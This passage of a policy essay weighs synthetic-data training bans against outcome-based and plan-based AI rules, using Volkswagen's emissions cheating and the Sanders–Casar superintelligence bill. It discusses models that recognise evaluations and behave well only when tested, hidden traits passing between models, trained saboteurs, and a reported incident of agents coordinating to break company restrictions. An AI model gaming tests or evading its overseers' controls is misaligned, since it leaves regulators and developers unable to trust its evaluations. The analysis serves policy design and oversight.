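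However, regulators don't need to understand a harm completely before they act. When the British government acted on feed in 1988, it had good evidence about how BSE spread but little idea of what it was, and Alarcon and colleagues say its origin is still unknown. Someone worried about subliminal learning could fairly ask regulators to act early too. But the pattern of BSE cases pointed to one ingredient in the feed, while nobody has yet traced a failure in a commercial AI model to a hidden trait in generated data.

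Even when substitutes exist, they can cause new problems. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments added them to the treaty. If developers could no longer use model-generated data, the obvious substitute would be more human data, including private messages and work emails that people would rather keep out of training sets.

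Providing for revision is the condition a legislature could most easily meet. It could follow the Montreal Protocol, which has a quick procedure for changing the limits on controlled substances and a slower one for changing the list of substances. An agency might then adjust a cap on synthetic web text each year, but extending the ban to reinforcement learning rollouts would require a vote of the legislature.

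A legislature could also copy the list itself, naming particular models instead of defining synthetic data. It could ban training on the output of models that tests have shown to pass on a dangerous trait or reproduce private records. A developer could check its files against the list, choose from thousands of other generators, and keep using its own model's revisions and rollouts unless that model was listed. This idea seems to merit more attention than another general definition, but a list can be evaded. Drug laws also list substances, and chemists have repeatedly got round them by altering a molecule slightly. Anyone can similarly fine-tune a listed model and release it under a new name. The law would have to cover descendants of listed models, so courts would again have to decide when one model is still the same as another.

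### What seven chosen cases can't show

These examples are too selective to show that laws can define substances but not techniques. All three successes concern physical substances and most of the four failures concern techniques, but the cases were chosen because their outcomes were already known and instructive. Drug schedules, which are not among them, list substances and have often failed to keep up with new drugs. A different selection might also include a technique that legislators defined well on the first attempt.

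Even sorting these definitions into successes and failures is debatable. In 1995, the British feed ban would have looked like a failure, because tens of thousands of infected cattle had been born under it. Some supporters of the European rules on modified plants would call them a success because they kept untested products off the market for two decades.

So three successes out of seven don't mean that a ban on synthetic data would have a 43% chance of working. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need to collect every such definition that some set of legislatures adopted over a fixed period, decide beforehand what counts as failure, and follow each one for the same number of years. Individual cases can still show how a definition goes wrong or gets repaired. From the contaminated feed mills, for example, a drafter can learn to check whether material that stays lawful for one use will pass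 through the same equipment as material for a forbidden use. In an AI company it usually will, since the same model, servers and staff often produce both the safety data and everything else.

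## Technology-specific and outcome-based rules compared

The sample ban forbids training on model-generated data. A legislature could instead forbid the harm it expects from that data and let developers decide how to avoid it, or require them to write a plan and follow it. An inspector would have to check something different in each case, so the choice depends on which worry about model-generated data the legislature has in mind.

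### Means, results and plans

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide what a company does into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage they apply to. A technology-specific rule applies to acting and names equipment or steps that companies must use or avoid. An outcome-based rule applies to output and sets a result to achieve or avoid, but leaves the method open. A management-based rule applies to planning and requires each company to identify its own hazards, decide how to control them and show that it does.

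A regulator worried about bacteria in sausages could order every factory to cook them at a certain temperature, or it could limit the bacteria in the finished sausages. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture adopted a management-based rule for meat and poultry, known as HACCP. The factory draws a flow chart of its production, lists what could go wrong at each step, and finds the points, such as the oven, where it can control a hazard. For each point it sets a limit, decides how often to measure, and says what it will do if a measurement falls outside the limit. Inspectors don't have to approve the plan beforehand, but they can read the records, take samples, and cite a factory that has a poor plan or ships contaminated meat.

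Coglianese and Lazer find that management-based rules work best where companies differ a good deal and regulators have trouble monitoring the results. Both conditions hold for AI, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend such rules for it. They accept that regulators can test an AI-assisted car brake the same way as any other brake, but doubt that a uniform test could cover a model that people use for everything from research to writing code.

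Few real rules are purely technology-specific or purely outcome-based. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University quotes a paper in which Coglianese and two colleagues describe rules about design and rules about performance as "end points along a spectrum", with each rule placed by how much discretion it leaves. The sample ban lies very near the design end because it leaves none.

### The case for banning the data

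The main advantage of banning synthetic training data is timing. An inspector can check a company's files in the week training starts to find out whether a model wrote the examples, long before anyone knows what the finished model will do. If the harm could be irreversible, early but crude evidence may be more useful than accurate evidence that comes too late. However, knowing that a model wrote the data does not establish that the data is dangerous. The inspector would find the same violation in a set of model-written refusals as in a set of number lists that could pass on a teacher model's hidden trait.

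A ban is also fairly clear. A developer that tells a model to write 10,000 refusals doesn't have to estimate any risk to know that it can't train on them. The ban is harder to apply to corrected essays, translations and scraped pages, and there are far more scraped pages than refusals. A legislature that cared only about deliberate generation could get a clear rule by leaving those cases out, but the rule would then not cover synthetic text scraped from the open web.

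Supporters can add that a ban leaves companies little to dispute. A developer knows much more about its model than any official does. If legality depends on whether the model is safe, the company will present expert evidence that the official may be unable to rebut. Coglianese and Crum agree that regulators are at a disadvantage but think this counts against a ban, since an official who knows too little to judge a company's tests may also know too little to choose which techniques to forbid.

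Under a strict ban on racial variables in AI tools, a lending model that never sees an applicant's race can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, because many neighbourhoods are segregated. To check whether the model turns down black applicants more often, a developer needs to know which applicants are black, and the ban could stop the developer from using that information to correct the model. A ban on model-generated data could cause the same problem. A model can learn to deceive or give dangerous advice from human writing alone, and the ban would take away many of the examples developers use to train those habits out.

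The parallel is imperfect because race is a fact about the applicant, and the model learns to discriminate from past human decisions, whereas model-generated data can have faults of its own. Someone who thinks those faults are worse than the ones in human writing could accept losing the corrections.

### The case for regulating results

An outcome-based rule addresses the harm directly. A limit on how often a model may give out instructions for poisonous gas applies whether people or machines wrote the training examples. But such a rule requires a definition of the harm that is precise enough to measure. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2024), which advises federal agencies on procedure, lists the lack of performance standards for words such as "safe" and "fair" among the obstacles to regulating AI. It also finds that risk regulation works better for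 predictable, easily quantified harms than for unknown ones.

Even a precise definition may need an impractical number of tests. Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of disguised requests, and a tester tries $n$ of them without seeing a failure. The chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably open. With 10,000 clean answers, $p$ could still be 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures in ten million such requests. This is tolerable for rude answers but not for help with a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that the tester's requests resemble those of real attackers, who will look for the ones the tester missed.

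Outcome-based rules permit protective uses of model output without having to list them. A developer could comply using Constitutional AI, a trained filter or examples written by people, and could switch methods without needing a court to decide whether the new one was lawful. A critic would reply that such a rule also permits dangerous uses, as long as the model passes the required tests. This flexibility is therefore justified only if the tests reliably identify dangerous models.

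Such rules also tend to outlive particular techniques, as the American restriction on prerecorded calls outlived the definition of an automatic dialler. But tests also go out of date, because published questions leak into training data, developers learn what the examiner looks for, and new abilities bring harms the tests don't cover. A regulator can replace a test without new legislation.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

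American law limits the nitrogen oxides that a new diesel car may emit, but doesn't prescribe how to meet the limit. Manufacturers used to show that they had met it by running the car on rollers in a laboratory, through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected this test from the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, along with speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

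Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. Two Volkswagens that met the limit in the laboratory far exceeded it on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

The limit on emissions was sound but the test failed, though the case is often presented as showing the weakness of outcome-based rules. American law already prohibited "defeat devices", meaning parts or software that weaken emission controls in ordinary driving. That prohibition is technology-specific, and its purpose is to prevent cheating on the outcome test. After the scandal, the European Union added road tests, which are harder for a car's software to recognise, for new models from 2017.

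Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that made its cars behave differently during emissions tests, but a language model may learn to behave differently during tests without anybody intending it. In 2026 researchers found that newer models increasingly recognise evaluations. A ban on defeat devices would be difficult to apply to behaviour that nobody programmed. A regulator could copy the road test by replaying real users' recorded requests, with their consent, to a new model. This works for single questions, such as one about bleach. It works less well for an agent that spends six hours changing files on a company's servers, because the servers are no longer in the state they were in when the user gave the task. A true road test also comes after release, which is too late to prevent some harms.

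### What a regulator can measure

Model collapse is the easiest to measure of the harms that might motivate a ban. A regulator could collect human writing in many dialects and on many subjects, keep it secret, and check how much probability each new model gives to the words that come next. Suppose the average loss per token on letters from Welsh farmers rises from 2.8 to 3.1 between two versions, while the loss on news stays the same. The typical probability of the right token has fallen by about a quarter, since $e^{-0.3}\approx 0.74$, and the new version is losing rare material. The damage is gradual and developers can keep the old text, so there is time to test for the damage and then correct it, and a rule about where training data comes from adds little. These tests don't cover harm to the web, because a company's model can pass all of them while its output crowds out human pages. A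 duty to label output seems more useful for that problem than testing models or banning synthetic training data.

Testers can measure an inherited trait once they suspect it. In the experiment with number lists, a question about favourite animals revealed that a student had acquired its teacher's preference for wolves. A tester who asked only about politics would have missed it. Comparing the student broadly with the model it started from improves the odds of finding such traits, but no set of questions covers every possible one. Unlike a test, a rule about origin can show the developer which teacher to examine and whether the student shares that teacher's starting weights.

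A model's output can reveal some laundering. A tester can search its answers for long passages from protected books or for patients' names. But a novelist may also object that a company used her books without a licence, even if the model never reproduces a sentence from them. No test of the final model can settle that complaint, because it concerns the company's conduct. Records of which generator wrote the data, and what that generator was trained on, are directly relevant to it.

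An outcome-based rule would work worst against copying. Two models may be equally good at chemistry because one company copied the other or because both hired good chemists, so a law that penalised similar results would punish honest competitors. The sensible target is dishonest access, although H.R. 8283 also covers breaches of contract.

A regulator can't wait for loss of human control to happen before acting, and developers may be slow to notice even its early forms. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got access to the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover it. A regulator therefore has to measure substitutes, such as a model's ability to hack or its tendency to resist shutdown.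 The possibility that a model might recognise it is being tested also matters most for these measurements. The case for stopping something in advance is strongest for this risk, although writing training data is only one way models speed up the development of their successors.

### A ban defined by capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is meant to stop that kind of progress, but it doesn't mention data. Its wording has already changed once. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the bill on 3 September 2026 covered systems that only match human performance. On the same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means roughly human ability at most intellectual work, so the bill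 as summarised could have outlawed Astra.

The text Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September sets a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that to count as superintelligence, a system must now beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Suppose examiners agree on 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 80, the average professional at 55 and the best specialist at 30. It is superintelligent when compared with the average adult or professional, but not with the best specialist. Splitting a few of its strong subjects into many smaller tasks could change that last result too. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called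 the September announcement naive about benchmarking and feared that authoritarians could game the rules. The new wording addresses only part of that criticism.

A second prohibition in the bill, which applies much earlier, covers systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six listed characteristics, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions.

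Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors' own press release says today's models can automate research and hack into computers, both traits the bill lists. The magazine also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mainly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill doesn't qualify the word "automate", and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

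The prohibition also covers developing or possessing such a system, which some safety work requires. GPT-Red is designed to trick other models. Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained saboteurs to test whether an audit would catch them. Anthropic keeps a model without safeguards to write examples for its filters. Unless an exemption applied, possessing any of these models could be illegal. An exemption would fit the bill's aims, because the sponsors' summary says the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and someone must possess a system to remove them.

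The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which the summary of the introduced text defines as AI trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to $8.4\times10^{24}$, just under the threshold, and one with 100 billion parameters comes to $1.2\times10^{25}$, just over it. A developer can calculate this before training, so the threshold is much easier to apply than the definition of superintelligence. But it is a poor measure of ability, since a student model with 3 billion parameters that learns from a large teacher on 10 trillion tokens needs only $1.8\times10^{23}$ operations. According to Wilkins, the head of the new department could move the threshold as the technology advances.

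The bill doesn't target alignment data. A developer below the threshold could use Constitutional AI throughout the pause, provided its model had none of the listed traits. A developer above the threshold could resume using it after the pause, with a charter from the department. But if a court read "development" to include fine-tuning, nobody could repair an existing large model during the pause.

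Supporters can fairly answer that a law with a perfectly clear line might come too late, and that the phrase "could lead to" is vague because the danger itself is vague. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies back the bill, so some people inside the industry also think the risk justifies a broad rule. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so the narrower bill would need to add a definition.

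### A safe harbour for alignment

The obvious way to keep the sample ban from blocking alignment work is to add an exception, such as "This section does not apply to data generated for the purpose of making an AI model safer." Lawyers call this a safe harbour. It would exempt the revised reply to the wifi request, the generated attacks that prepare a model for real ones, and the examples used to train a filter.

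Rollouts show what is wrong with it. Take a correct list of cleaning products that a householder should never mix. Rewarding it makes the model more accurate about chemistry, better at following the question and less likely to poison anyone, all in one update of the weights. There is no separate safety rollout to exempt. A developer that scores both qualities might use the total

$$r = r_{\text{safety}} + k\,r_{\text{skill}}$$

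and choose $k$ freely. With $k=100$, skill determines almost everything the model learns, although every rollout has also had a safety score. A legislature could cap $k$ at 1, but the units are arbitrary. The developer could mark skill from 0 to 1,000 and safety from 0 to 1, and comply.

Companies can relabel capability training as safety training without being dishonest. Secure code is a safety matter, and a model that writes secure code is usually a better programmer. If the clause required safety to be the "primary" purpose, companies would state that purpose in a memo before each run, and the memos would be an inspector's only evidence.

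A list of permitted methods avoids questions about purpose, but it would go out of date like any other definition that names techniques. It would also be too broad, because Constitutional AI can be used to train for goals other than harmlessness. A developer could give the judging model the principle "choose the reply whose code runs faster" and so use a permitted method to make a model better at programming.

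The safe harbour could instead depend on results. The developer would train one model with the synthetic data and one without, and the exception would apply if the model trained with the data was safer but not much more capable. The comparison is a sound experiment, but it would be an odd legal test because training with the data would be an offence unless the resulting model met both conditions. The test would also penalise a method for making a model both safer and more useful.

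Quantity is easier to check than purpose, and the published alignment datasets are tiny compared with the synthetic text used in pretraining. A law could therefore let each developer use up to a billion tokens of generated documents a year for any purpose. Most of the value to alignment from written examples would fit within that limit, but so would a small, well-chosen set of mathematics solutions. The allowance would not help with rollouts, which a long training run produces in much larger amounts, or keep out hidden traits, which need very little data. It is probably the least bad of these exceptions to a blunt ban, but a legislature that has to add so many fixes might do better to start with another kind of rule.

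### Licences, records, limits and expiry dates

| Rule | What it requires | Harm it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Approval before training or release | Loss of control | Delay, and an advantage for large companies |
| Record-keeping | A log of generators, instructions and amounts | Laundering | Prevents nothing by itself |
| Limit on the synthetic share | A maximum percentage of model-generated text | Collapse | Ignores what the text contains |
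| Test of the generating model | A check of the teacher before the student trains | Inherited traits | Misses traits that nobody tests for |
| Expiry date | Renewal by the legislature | Any, alongside another rule | Companies may simply wait |

A licensing rule's effect on alignment work depends largely on what each licence covers. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, developers would submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Wilkins says they would also have to open their data centres and other infrastructure to the department. If the department approved each model, an alignment team could still try twenty versions of a data set in a month, but requiring approval for each data set would stop that work almost as surely as the sample ban would.

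Marcus prefers a standard that he quotes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It would allow more capable general systems only when their developers can demonstrate "with high assurance" to an independent authority that the systems have sufficient alignment, control and oversight. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the relevant knowledge. There is no agreement yet on what evidence would give high assurance, so the standard might operate as a ban for some time. A developer that also had to obey the sample ban would have to prove that its model was aligned while being barred from using most of the methods for aligning it.

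Records and generator tests work better together. If a log shows that one model wrote 400 data sets, a single careful examination of that model covers all of them. If somebody discovers a hidden trait in the model two years later, they can also use the log to find which student models to check. Neither rule should require every generator to pass, since a model designed to write attacks for red-teaming will fail any test of good behaviour.

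An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a definition before it is too far out of date. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would end its programme for testing advanced AI after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent rules within 360 days and update it every year. The bill's text on Congress.wiki requires the plan to draw on data and lessons from the tests. Congress would therefore have evidence that most expiry clauses don't provide when it voted on renewal.

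Seven years would be too long for a rule about training methods, given how much they changed between 2022 and 2026. An expiry date also suits a testing programme better than it suits the sample ban, which forbids training on generated data but not generating it. A company could generate synthetic text during the last year of the ban and start training on it as soon as the law lapsed.

### An alternative clause

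The following clause combines a duty to plan with a limit on results. No legislator drafted it either.

> A developer that spends more than $10 million a year on computing and trains a model on AI-generated data shall (a) record which model generated the data, which model it descends from, what instructions it received and how much data it generated; (b) test the generating model for the listed harms before training and at intervals during training, and explain in writing why any fault it shows will not pass to the trained model; (c) compare the trained model with the model it started from, using tests that played no part in training and realistic samples of ordinary use; and (d) neither release the trained model nor give it unsupervised work inside the company while it exceeds the regulator's limit for any listed harm. The regulator shall publish the list of harms and may run secret tests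 of its own. This section expires after four years.

The data's origin triggers the duties but never makes training unlawful by itself. A developer with a doubtful case, such as a corrected essay, can log it and continue training, as under China's rule.

The pipeline in Constitutional AI illustrates how this rule would apply. The helpful model answers the wifi request by recommending a hacking app, so it fails the test in (b). The developer explains that it discards these first replies and trains only on the revisions. That would be a good explanation for most faults, but it is incomplete if the new model starts from the same pretrained weights as the one that wrote the revisions, because traits have passed between such models through harmless-looking text. The developer therefore needs the comparison in (c) to show that the fine-tuned model hasn't picked up the earlier model's willingness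 to help with burglary, including kinds that no revision mentions.

Next, a separate model judges 182,831 pairs of answers. One log entry can cover them all because the judge and the 16 principles stay the same. Testing the judge includes showing it each pair in a sample twice, with the order of the answers swapped, to check for the bias towards one position that Lee and colleagues found in a small labeller.

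The clause is hardest to apply to reinforcement learning. The model generates rollouts from roughly 1.28 million prompts, and its weights change with every update, so each batch comes from a slightly different version. Logging every version would be pointless. The developer would instead record the starting weights, the prompts and the settings, and test the model at intervals. Five rounds of 10,000 test prompts would add about 4% to the number of prompts. These tests might have caught the point at which Bai and colleagues' overtrained model began comforting people who asked about terrorism, but only if someone read the answers, because a list of harms is unlikely to include excessive reassurance.

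Suppose the finished model still explains how to hack a neighbour's wifi when the request is in Welsh. Under (d), the developer can't release it, but it can generate Welsh examples that afternoon, train on them and test again. Under the sample ban, it would have to delay the release and hire Welsh writers. Repeated attempts do tempt developers to keep training until the model passes by luck. If the regulator's secret test returns only a pass or a fail, each attempt reveals at most one bit of information, and a limit of, say, ten attempts would keep the test useful.

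The clause's main weakness is that the developer does most of the testing, as Volkswagen did. Secret tests and replayed conversations help, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the developer's tests from its records. None of these measures reliably exposes a model that behaves well whenever its inputs look like a test.

The clause would also disappoint anyone whose main worry is machines training machines. It covers unsupervised work inside the company, because a model that designs its successor may never be sold, but a developer that passed the tests could still generate data as fast as its computers allowed. Slowing that down would require a licence or a capability limit for the largest models, and defining the capability is an unsolved problem. A legislature could put such a rule in a separate section, so that if a court found "superintelligence" too vague to enforce, it could strike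 out that section and leave the record-keeping and testing requirements in force.
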